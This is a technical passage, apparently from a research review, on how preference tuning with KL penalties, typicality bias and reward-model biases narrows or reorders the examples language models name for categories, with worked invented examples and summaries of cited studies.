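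Embeddings may also be a poor way to detect the effects of tuning. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined 23 models, including base and tuned versions, and measured how typical each action was of a moral category such as harm, where a killing is more typical than a slap. Even at each model's best layer, the internal measure correlated with people's judgements at 0.37 on average, and related base and tuned versions gave similar results.

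When Li and colleagues trained four models with DPO on people's moral judgements, the models soon preferred the right answers, but the arrangement of the actions in their internal representations hardly changed. Tuning might likewise change which festivals a model names without much changing how it represents them internally, so a researcher interested in the model's answers should measure those directly.

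### A fair comparison between the two versions

Repeated naming fits the festival question best, but a base model needs a completion prompt, a text that the answer would naturally continue, such as "Asked to name a festival, she wrote down the word". Pedrotti and colleagues put a worked question and answer before the real question. The worked example can affect the result, since a model given "apple" as an example of a fruit may give more obvious answers than one given "durian". One remedy is to rotate several examples and use the same set for both models.

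The tuned model should get the completion prompt as well, or the comparison mixes two changes. Developers normally run tuned models with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The model saw this pattern throughout post-training, and it may trigger habits that plain text does not. A researcher can separate the two effects with three tallies:

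1. the base model with the completion prompt
2. the tuned model with the same completion prompt
3. the tuned model with the chat template

Tallies 1 and 2 differ because of training, while tallies 2 and 3 differ because of how the question is asked. If the top examples change only in tally 3, the tuned model still has the base model's ranking in some sense, but ordinary users will not see it.

At a temperature of 1, a program samples from the model's probabilities as they are. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, so an 80:20 split between two answers becomes 94:6. If a researcher ran the base model at 1 and the tuned model at 0.5, the tuned model would give less varied answers even if the two had identical probabilities.

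Temperature can't change the order of single-token answers, but it can change the order of longer ones because sampling applies it to each token in turn. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins 60% of its answers with "Eid" and 40% with "Christmas", and the Eid answers divide equally between Eid al-Fitr and Eid al-Adha. Christmas then leads with 40%, and each Eid has 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the split on the first token becomes 69:31. Each Eid now has 35% and Christmas has 31%, so Christmas falls from first to last without any further training.

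Sampling both models at a temperature of 1, with no other filter, gives the cleanest test of what training changed. Developers often recommend other settings for their chat models, and a second run at those settings shows what users are likely to get.

Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more like people's. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models gave the first word they associated with a cue. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave very uniform answers even at a temperature of 2, and the models' associations became less typical of people's as the temperature rose. Paris-Colombo and colleagues tried eight temperatures from 0 to 1. Models matched people on individual measures at some temperatures, but on all three measures at none. Some of the matches for GPT-4o and Gemini were at 0, where one would expect the least human-like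 variety, so a match on one measure can be a coincidence.

Both models may give unusable answers. Even with a completion prompt, a base model may continue with something other than a festival. A tuned model may name three festivals, ask what kind the user has in mind, or decline to pick one. If 30 of 100 answers are unusable and 35 are "Christmas", Christmas makes up 35% of all answers but 50% of the usable ones. Researchers should report both figures for each model. Discarding refusals could hide the effect being measured if a model declines mainly when it would otherwise have named something sensitive.

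**One answer or a list.** A model asked for ten festivals names rarer ones than a model asked for one. But a list can name Christmas only once, so it doesn't show how strongly the model favours it. Longer lists also include more rare examples, so Paris-Colombo and colleagues gave each model's list a target length drawn from the lengths of people's lists.

Researchers also have to decide how to score a list. Pedrotti and colleagues ranked people's exemplars once by how many people gave each one and once by a combined score that also counts how early it came. The two rankings agreed on the top exemplar 77% of the time, but on the order of the top five only 13.9%. A study that scored a base model's lists one way and a tuned model's the other way could find displacement that came only from the scoring.

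A program that compares strings will count "Christmas", "Xmas" and "Christmas Day" as three answers, although they name the same festival. Splitting one exemplar this way lowers its rank and makes the answers look more varied. The effect would be serious if a base model used many spellings and its tuned version only one, because more consistent spelling would then look like a narrower range of exemplars. Pedrotti and colleagues acknowledge that their matching treated the singular and plural of "Christmas fir" as different answers, though they think they missed few matches as a result.

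The researcher should decide which names belong together before looking at the tallies. A language model can do much of this sorting, as long as people check a sample. *The Grounding Gap* used a small model from Google to sort other models' answers into types. When people re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation with human data changed by only about 0.01.

### Judging offence and familiarity

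The same shortcut would be risky for deciding which answers are offensive, because the tuned models available for the job have been through the kind of training under study. If that training makes models treat beer as a sensitive subject, the model judging the answers could do the same. The researcher would then find that tuning removes "offensive" drinks, when both the naming and the judging only reflect the training. The low correlations that Li and colleagues found for moral categories are another reason for caution.

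The raters should be people from the language community who are independent of both the developer and the hypothesis. They should see the exemplars in random order, without learning which model named them or how often. The researcher could ask how likely someone in their community is to take offence at this example of a festival. The researcher should also collect the ratings before seeing how the tuned model's answers changed. Otherwise it's easy to notice that a festival has disappeared and then think of a reason somebody might object to it.

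Even if the offence ratings are good, a tuned model could favour inoffensive exemplars for a reason unrelated to offence. Familiar things are often inoffensive, partly because people have had time to get used to them. The typicality bias described earlier would lead people comparing answers to pick the familiar exemplars, and the tuned model would then favour the offensive ones less, even if nobody had objected to them.

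The effect of familiarity on typicality ratings, which Hampton found, may be strongest when people know little about the subject. In *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, IT professionals and other people rated how typical various things are as examples of artificial intelligence, and how familiar those things were. The two ratings correlated at 0.35 among the non-professionals and at 0.05 among the professionals. Someone who compares answers about other people's festivals also knows little about the subject, so familiarity may affect their judgments too.

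One way to control for familiarity is to compare exemplars that are equally familiar and equally common in the base model's answers, but not equally offensive. With enough exemplars, a researcher can use all of them in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

log(tuned share) = a + b × log(base share) + c × offensiveness + d × familiarity

If tuning changes nothing, b is 1 and the other coefficients are 0. Narrowing raises b above 1 because exemplars that were already common gain share and rare ones lose it. A negative c means that offensive exemplars lost more share than expected from their base share and familiarity, as the hypothesis about inoffensive examples predicts. The equation needs large samples or exact probabilities because an exemplar that never appears in a sample has a share of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

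Ratings of offence and familiarity may have to come from different groups, because offence depends on the community whose language the model is using, while the typicality bias depends on what was familiar to the people who compared answers during training. If developers do not disclose who those people were, a researcher can only approximate what was familiar to them by using ratings from a similar group.

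### Three measures, worked on one example

Suppose a researcher asks a base model 100 times to name "a drink served at a celebration" and gets the following answers (the numbers are invented):

| Drink | Answers out of 100 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | 40 | 0.16 |
| Wine | 30 | 0.09 |
| Juice | 20 | 0.04 |
| Tea | 10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100 | 0.30 |

Adding the words "at a celebration" changes which drinks are typical. In *THINGSplus*, coffee is the most typical of 19 drinks and eggnog the least, but many people would serve eggnog at a Christmas party. The base model and its tuned version must therefore get the same wording.

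The **effective number of exemplars** measures how varied the model's answers are. The squares of each drink's share of the answers add up to 0.30, which is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives 3.33, so the answers are as varied as if the model chose evenly among 3.33 drinks. Ecologists use the same formula for species. In Liu and colleagues' example, a forest with ten equally common kinds of tree has an effective number of 10, while a forest with two kinds, split 90% to 10%, has an effective number of about 1.2.

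The formula belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that name exemplar i, and a higher q gives more weight to common exemplars. With q = 0, the formula counts the different drinks and gives 4. As q approaches 1, it becomes a measure based on entropy and gives 3.60. With q = 2, it gives 3.33. The count is the least reliable of the three because it keeps rising as the researcher collects more answers and rare ones turn up.

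Small samples also distort the version with q = 2. With only eight answers per request, as in Parikh's census, the squared shares from this model would add up to 0.39 on average, which corresponds to 2.6 drinks instead of 3.33. The distortion is greater for models with more varied answers, so it makes narrowing look smaller than it is. The sum can be estimated without this distortion by pairing each answer only with the other answers and calculating the share of pairs that match.

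The effective number also treats all differences as equal. It counts beer as equally different from wine and from tea, so a model that names four kinds of beer would seem as varied as this one. Liu and colleagues adjust for similarity in their work on images of Vienna, where two churches add less variety than a church and an opera house.

**Rank correlation.** This measures whether two tallies put exemplars in the same order. For n exemplars without ties, Spearman's version is:

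ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an exemplar's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose people in a survey named wine most often, followed by beer, juice and tea. Compared with the base model, wine and beer have each moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same calculation works for a base model and its tuned version, where a value below 1 points to displacement.

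Swapping juice and tea would also give a correlation of 0.8, but a change in the top answer matters more to users than a change at the bottom, so researchers should report the top answer as well. Chance can also reorder exemplars. Juice would come out ahead of wine in about 7% of tallies of 100 answers from this same model, but almost never in tallies of 1,000. Researchers can check for this by correlating two tallies from the base model. The correlation between the base and tuned models is evidence of displacement only if it is clearly lower than that.

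The **share of answers rated offensive** depends on who rates them. Suppose independent raters come from a community where many people avoid alcohol for religious reasons, and they judge beer and wine likely to offend. The share is then 40% + 30% = 70%. Raters in Munich might object to none of the four drinks, so the share would be 0% for the same answers.

The result also depends on what share of raters must object for an answer to count as offensive. If 60% of the raters object to beer and wine, a majority rule counts 70% of answers as offensive, but a two-thirds rule counts none. The researcher should choose the rule in advance.

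A change in this share does not by itself show displacement. Beer and wine are already the base model's two most common answers, so narrowing alone could push the share above 70% without changing the order.

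## How preference tuning can narrow or reorder the examples

Preference tuning includes a penalty that keeps the model close to the one it started from. According to a short formula that describes the balance between this penalty and the raters' preferences, a preference for familiar answers narrows the range of examples without changing their order. A rarer example can still overtake a common one if raters like it sufficiently more, and the formula gives how much more.

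### The target of preference tuning

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score, the reward. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A gap of 1 means that the better answer wins 73% of them.

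If tuning only maximised the reward, the ideal model would give its highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this collapse as a flaw in the objective itself. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the tuned model's probability for each answer, t(y), with the base model's probability, p(y). Tuning tries to maximise

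Σ t(y) r(y) − β Σ t(y) log(t(y) / p(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the base model. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. That is possible only if r(y) − β log(t(y)/p(y)) has the same value for every answer. If c stands for this value, solving for t(y) gives

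t(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) × e^(−c/β)

The last factor is the same for every answer and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the tuned probability is proportional to the base probability times e^(r(y)/β). In the ideal case, DPO gives the same result.

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. In that case, the probabilities p(y) come from the SFT model, and any reordering that SFT caused carries over. The examples below start from the base model to keep the arithmetic simple.

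Because e^(r(y)/β) is never zero, every answer that the base model could give remains possible after tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only if "collapse" means that other answers become impossible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two initially equally likely answers whose rewards differ by only 0.1. With a β of 0.001, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so the worse answer would never appear in a tally of the model's answers.

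### How typicality bias sharpens the distribution

Raters who prefer familiar answers will pass that preference on to the reward. Zhang and colleagues represent this by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The base model's probability for an answer is used to measure its familiarity, because the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

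Putting this reward into the formula for t(y) adds a factor of e^(α log p(y)/β), which is the same as p(y)^(α/β). Together with the p(y) that was already there, it gives

t(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × e^(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, tuning raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales the results. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. For one-token answers, a γ of 2 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

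### Evidence that raters prefer the typical

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of model responses rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. For each response, they calculated the average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. Then they tested whether the difference in these averages predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

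The more typical response tended to be the more helpful one, with an α of 0.57 under the Llama model and 0.65 under the GLM model. When the gap in typicality was one standard deviation, the more typical response had about a 59% chance of being more helpful, where 50% would mean no bias. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, α was lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked which response was more probable under five base models. The preferred response was more probable in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred responses may have been more probable just because they were better. In one dataset, GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred responses.

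Even the result from the matched pairs has other possible explanations. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing is easier to predict and more helpful. Length could also contribute, because the first words of a text are the hardest to predict, so a longer response tends to be more predictable per token on average. Raters may like longer responses for other reasons, and the regression on the matched pairs did not adjust for length.

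Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula needs the log probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.003. With a β of 0.1, γ would then be 1.03, which is almost no sharpening. For a one-token answer, the total and the average are the same, and γ would be 6.7.

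In the drinks example, beer makes up 40% of the base model's answers. A γ of 1.03 would leave it at about 40%, while a γ of 6.7 would raise it to 87%. The larger γ would apply to "Name a drink" only if people judge one-word answers with the same bias as paragraphs, which the HelpSteer test cannot show. In a long response, the average also depends mostly on phrasing and very little on which example the writer chose.

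Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. If tuning biased a model's judgements further toward the typical, each generation of models could narrow the next further. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this increased bias in two families of models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from each training stage wrote short stories and then judged pairs of stories by the other family.

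The tuned models wrote more predictable stories than their base models, but they hardly differed from them in how they judged stories. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, the estimated preference for the more predictable one never rose by as much as one percentage point after tuning. The data don't rule out an increase of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

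OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly toward predictable stories, by two to three points on an average pair. A model used as a judge may therefore have some typicality bias before any tuning. The study covered only ten story prompts and two small model families, and none of the judges chose between examples of a category.

### Narrowing without a change of order

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order. If p(i) is larger than p(j), then p(i)^γ is larger than p(j)^γ for any positive γ. Typicality bias can therefore make the most probable example much more dominant, but it can't by itself put another example first.

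This holds for complete answers, but not always for exemplars, because one exemplar can have several names. Suppose a base model gives Eid al-Fitr in 50% of its answers, half of them spelled "Eid al-Fitr" and half "Eid ul-Fitr", and Christmas in 40%. If γ is 2, each spelling of Eid gets a weight of 0.25² = 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. Christmas gets 0.4² = 0.16, so it now ranks first.

Festivals with names from languages that use non-Latin scripts often have several English spellings, which split each festival's probability. Sharpening could therefore make these festivals less likely even if raters have no preference about them. The same could happen to an example that the base model puts in many different sentences. A researcher who merges the spellings, as a fair tally requires, would then find displacement caused by sharpening alone. Comparing the probabilities of the separate spellings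 would reveal the cause.

### When a rarer example overtakes a favourite

Dividing the tuned probability of exemplar i by that of exemplar j removes the rescaling factor. Taking logarithms gives

log(t(i)/t(j)) = γ log(p(i)/p(j)) + (u(i) − u(j))/β

If j was the more common exemplar, i overtakes it only when the right-hand side is positive, which means that

(u(i) − u(j))/β > γ log(p(j)/p(i))

The left side is i's advantage in quality, and the right side is j's head start. "Quality" here means everything other than familiarity that affects the reward, including how comfortable raters feel with the answer. A stronger typicality bias raises γ, which makes it harder for i to overtake j.

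GX-Chen and colleagues derive the version of this condition without typicality bias, where γ is 1. In one of their simulations, the more likely of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1. The condition predicted that the rarer answer would become the more likely one once β fell below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

Since γ is 1 + α/β, multiplying both sides of the condition by β gives a simpler form:

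u(i) − u(j) > (α + β) log(p(j)/p(i))

A weaker KL penalty therefore makes overtaking easier. The required advantage approaches zero as β does if there is no typicality bias, but with the bias it must exceed α log(p(j)/p(i)) however weak the penalty is.

The invented drinks example shows both effects. Suppose first that the four drinks are equally good answers and that γ is 2. Squaring the shares and rescaling them gives the second column of figures below. Now suppose raters also dislike answers that mention alcohol, which multiplies the weights of beer and wine by 0.2. Rescaling again gives the last column.

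| | Base model | Sharpening only | Sharpening and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 40% | 53% | 32% |
| Wine | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Juice | 20% | 13% | 40% |
| Tea | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Effective number of exemplars | 3.33 | 2.54 | 3.28 |
| Share of alcoholic drinks | 70% | 83% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with base model | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Sharpening alone raises the share of alcoholic examples, so in a community that objects to alcohol, a tuned model with typicality bias and no other preference would cause more offence than its base model.

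With the penalty, juice moves from third place to first, but the effective number of exemplars is almost the same as in the base model because the penalty flattens the distribution about as much as sharpening steepened it. A researcher who measured only diversity would conclude that tuning had changed very little.

With a β of 0.1, a reward penalty of only 0.16 multiplies an example's weight by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would produce that penalty by choosing a non-alcoholic drink over an equally familiar alcoholic one 54% of the time, a preference that hardly anyone would notice.

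Without typicality bias, juice overtakes beer if the penalty multiplies beer's weight by less than 0.5. The multiplier has to be below 0.25 when γ is 2, and below 0.125 when γ is 3.

The earlier regression comparing tuned and base shares can separate the two effects. The coefficient b on the base share corresponds to γ, and the coefficient c on offensiveness corresponds to the negative of the penalty divided by β. For the last column of the table, b would be 2 and c would be log(0.2), about −1.6. Real data would fit less neatly because training never reaches the ideal result exactly and raters have other preferences too.

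### How a majority among raters becomes near-certainty

Typicality bias isn't needed for narrowing. Slocum and colleagues prove that preference tuning exaggerates any majority opinion among the raters. Suppose a share m of them prefers one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the two is log(m/(1 − m)). Dividing the gap by β and applying the exponential, as in the formula for t(y), multiplies the first answer's odds over the second by

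(m / (1 − m))^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, the ratio m/(1 − m) is 4. With a β of 0.1, tuning raises this ratio to the tenth power, which is just over a million. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the tuned model would give the first answer 99.9999% of the time. With a β of 0.01, the power would be 100.

Even a slim majority of raters can reverse the base model's order. Beer was twice as common as juice in the base model. If 55% of raters prefer juice and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies juice's odds against beer by about 7.4, making juice about 3.7 times as common as beer. If the same majority preferred beer, beer would become about 15 times as common as juice. Amplifying the majority's preference can therefore narrow the examples or displace the most common one, depending on whether the majority agrees with the base model.

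Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty's combination of two rewards, one for answers that have high probability under the base model and one for variety, as measured by entropy. The same β controls both, so developers who lower it to let the model learn more from the raters also weaken the reward for variety.

Preference tuning amplifies the majority's choice whether or not the minority is mistaken. This is useful when most people pick the correct answer and the rest misread the question, because the model should then side with the majority almost every time. In HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons of model responses, raters disagree with one another 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But when people disagree about which festival to name, usually nobody has made a mistake.

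The majority is also a majority of the raters, whose preferences may differ from those of the model's users. If most raters prefer a music festival to the religious procession that most speakers of the language would name first, a small β would make the model name the music festival most of the time.

### Collapse among equally good answers

Under the formula, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. A festival that was three times as common as another stays three times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this already limits variety, since tuning never makes a good but rare answer more common relative to an equally rewarded one. They argue that training therefore favors a narrow set of answers by design, at least under common settings, because a small β also magnifies tiny differences in reward.

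In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either the number 1 or the number 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random starting points. All but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. It predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s will stay the same, but nearly every run stopped producing one of the numbers. A run that settles on 2 even reverses the base model's order, although both numbers earn the same reward.

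The way training proceeds may account for this. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified case in which a model picks one outcome at a time and learns from the reward. They show that the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

d/dt log(t(i)/t(j)) = t(i) a(i) − t(j) a(j)

where a(i) is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. Because each term includes the outcome's own probability, an outcome that the model already gives often receives a larger boost.

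Suppose a model answers 1 in 50% of cases, answers 2 in 30%, and gives an unusable answer in the other 20%. Either number earns a reward of 1 and an unusable answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both numbers are 0.2 above it. The boost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for 2. The model therefore moves further toward 1, although both answers are equally good.

When every answer earns the same reward, none is above average, so in Sinha and colleagues' equation the ratio changes only through random variation in which answers the model tries. This result is more limited than their claim that collapse is unavoidable. The KL penalty also works against the drift, though they argue that developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse.

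Early in tuning, when many answers to "Name a festival" may still be unusable, each round of training would add the most probability to the festival the model already names most often. Learning to give usable answers could therefore also narrow the range of festivals the model names.

### Do real rewards penalise offensive examples?

Tuning favours inoffensive exemplars only if offensive ones receive lower rewards. Developers do try to lower the reward for some kinds of offence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* lists offensiveness and social bias among the features developers use reinforcement learning to discourage. Developers also write guidelines for the raters who judge which responses are more helpful, honest or harmless.

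A guideline about harmful responses would apply directly to an insult or to instructions for making a weapon, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a model names Holi or Oktoberfest as an example of a festival. Preference tuning could still penalize some examples indirectly if the reward model learns to associate certain words with responses that raters rejected.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such associations in ten publicly available reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

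In a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, the top answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the bottom ones included slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape and murder. A Llama-based reward model from the same developer gave "freedom" its highest score, and most of its lowest-scoring answers were fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to names of groups of people, such as "Blacks" in the Gemma-based model and "homosexuals" in the Llama-based one.

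A low score for "murderers" as the greatest thing ever is no sign of excessive caution, because the word is a bad answer. The scores for groups are more revealing. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring short token sequences in the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest thing ever and the worst. If the scores reflected only how well the word answered the question, it shouldn't score very low on two opposite questions.

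Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible. Words for minority groups often occur in hateful text, so they may appear in rejected responses far more often than in preferred ones. A reward model could then learn to give lower scores to responses that contain those words. Programs that detect hate speech have made a similar mistake with "Muslim" and "mosque". Such a reward model might penalise a religious festival because its name appears alongside hateful text in the training data, even if the festival itself is inoffensive.

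They could not confirm this explanation, because developers document their training data poorly. They did compare the reward models with people, using a website called EloEverything where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data covered more than 7,000 items, 12,515 users and 1.8 million choices. The table gives each item's position among people and its average position among the reward models, where 1 is the best:

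| Item | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Reward models may avoid sensitive subjects, but that can explain only part of the difference between the two rankings. It would fit the large drops for sex and for Black people. But "Electronics" fell further than "Sex" did, though it seems unlikely to offend anyone. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the reward models ranked it considerably higher. The human ranking also comes from the website's users, who aren't a representative sample and who saw pictures and could ask for more information about an item.

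The reward models also tended to score common English words higher. This was true of all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, eight when it asked for the greatest and seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional tone. The effect remained clear in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

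This is some evidence of typicality bias in one-word answers, where per-token and whole-response probability are the same. The evidence is uneven, however, and a word's overall frequency is only a rough guide to how typical it is as an answer, since "Christmas" and "Monday" are both common words.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so some of its preferences can come from that model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama favour words about agency, such as freedom and achievement, while those based on Gemma favour words about communion, such as love and connection. The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way. A model tuned with a reward model built from a different base model could therefore pick up that base model's preferences.

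Reward models can also exaggerate slight patterns in the raters' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like while keeping the rest of the content much the same. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the comparisons.

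The vague responses in that experiment made many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise general claims less than specific ones because general claims are harder to prove wrong. A reward model with the same bias might score "a harvest festival" above a named one. Their test of vagueness used questions about research on language processing, so it is unknown whether the bias extends to one-word answers. If it does, a named festival could lose reward even if the people who compared the answers had nothing against it.

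## The pull toward the ideal example

A tuned model might pass over offensive examples because its reward model scored them low, or because it favours good examples and few people consider the offensive ones good. People's first thoughts lean toward what is good as well as what is common. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in language models. They call the influence of what is common the descriptive part of an answer and the influence of what is good the prescriptive part. One of their experiments compares five base models with their tuned versions.

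### An invented hobby

The first experiment adapts the human experiment about "flubbing". In an early version of the paper, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), the prompts for GPT-4 described a hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours each of 100 people spent on it. The hours followed a bell curve with a mean of 45, and each number had a grade from A+ to D−. As in the human version, one prompt described health benefits and graded high numbers best, while another described health risks and graded low numbers best. Both included an instruction to give the first number that came to mind.

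Across 100 runs of each prompt, GPT-4's answers averaged 46.7 when high numbers had the best grades and 36.5 when low numbers did. When asked for the average instead, GPT-4 stayed close to 45, so it had not misread the data. Random grades produced no significant shift.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the request, including "Give one representative number", and the answers shifted toward the better grades every time. When they told GPT-4 not to go higher than the likely values, its answers still averaged 47.0, against a reported average of 44.5.

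GPT-4's answers fell by 8.5 hours in response to a health risk but rose by only 1.7 hours in response to a benefit. A stronger response to harm than to benefit would fit the hypothesis about inoffensive examples, but Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B showed the opposite pattern. Their answers averaged 54 when high numbers were good and 46 to 47 when low numbers were good. The second result is slightly above the mean, and so away from the ideal, yet the paper marks it as significant for Mixtral.

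Some models' answers also varied less than the hours they were given. The hours had a standard deviation of at least 10, while GPT-3.5's answers had one of about 6 with neutral grades and between 4 and 5 with the other two sets. GPT-3.5 could report the average accurately but didn't reproduce the spread. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same mismatch in other tasks and traces it to post-training. Llama 2 7B was an exception, with answers that varied more than the hours.

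### How the two parts combine

In the human data on flubbing, the best-fitting formula multiplies how common an amount is by an exponential of its value:

P(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(v(x))

Here p(x) is how common the amount x is and v(x) is how good it is. The formula for preference tuning has the same form, with the reward divided by β in place of v(x). If a base model has already picked up the human lean from people's writing, preference tuning multiplies the probabilities again:

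t(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(v(x)) × e^(r(x)/β)

Because the exponents add together, tuning strengthens the lean if raters reward the qualities that writers already favoured, and weakens or reverses it if raters reward other qualities.

For a bell curve, the formula also gives the size of the shift. If the value rises by k with each hour and the standard deviation is σ, the mean moves by kσ² and the spread stays the same. With a σ of 10, k is 0.017 for GPT-4's upward shift and 0.085 for its downward shift. The smaller spread in GPT-3.5's answers needs a separate explanation, such as sharpening.

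### Five hundred real quantities

The glubbing experiment shows that a prompt can shift a model's answers toward the ideal. To find out whether answers about familiar things already lean that way, Sivaprasad and colleagues collected 500 quantities from ten areas of life, including health, school, city life and tourism. One was the number of graffiti incidents in a city in a month. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the average of each quantity, the ideal, and the first number that came to mind, which is the sample.

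They define the shift as

shift = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive shift means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. For daily hours of television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so the shift is 0.11. Dividing by the distance between average and ideal puts different quantities on one scale, and here gives 0.07. A result above 1 means that the sample went past the ideal. For weekly loads of laundry, GPT-4 gave an average of 2.06, an ideal of 3.15 and a sample of 4.10, for a result of 1.87.

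The comparison between base and tuned models uses only the direction of the shift. For five pairs of Llama models, the table gives the share of samples on the ideal side of the average. The last column gives the probability of a gap between base and tuned models at least as large as the one observed if tuning made no difference.

| Llama pair | Base | Tuned | Rise in points | Probability by chance |
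|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 60.7% | 6.8 | 3% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 64.2% | 2.9 | 34% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 68.8% | 6.6 | 3% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 71.6% | 10.8 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 5.1 | 6% |

These probabilities come from a standard test for two shares, which divides the rise by its expected random error:

z = (tuned − base) / √(2m(1 − m)/n)

where m is the mean of the two shares and n is the number of quantities, taken here as 500. The true number was probably a little lower, since GPT-4 gave usable answers for only 444 and a share of 53.9% is not a whole number out of 500. With an n of 444, the probabilities for the first and third pairs rise to about 4%.

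Testing five pairs makes it more likely that at least one will show a large rise by chance, so a careful researcher would require the probability of a chance result to be below 1% for each. Only the fourth pair meets that standard. The pairs are more convincing together, because the share rose in all five, by an average of 6.4 points. The models all answered the same questions, so an unlucky choice of questions could have affected every pair in the same way. But even if the random errors were identical in all five, the probability of a rise this large by chance would be only about 3%. Tuning therefore probably increased the share, if the figures are correct.

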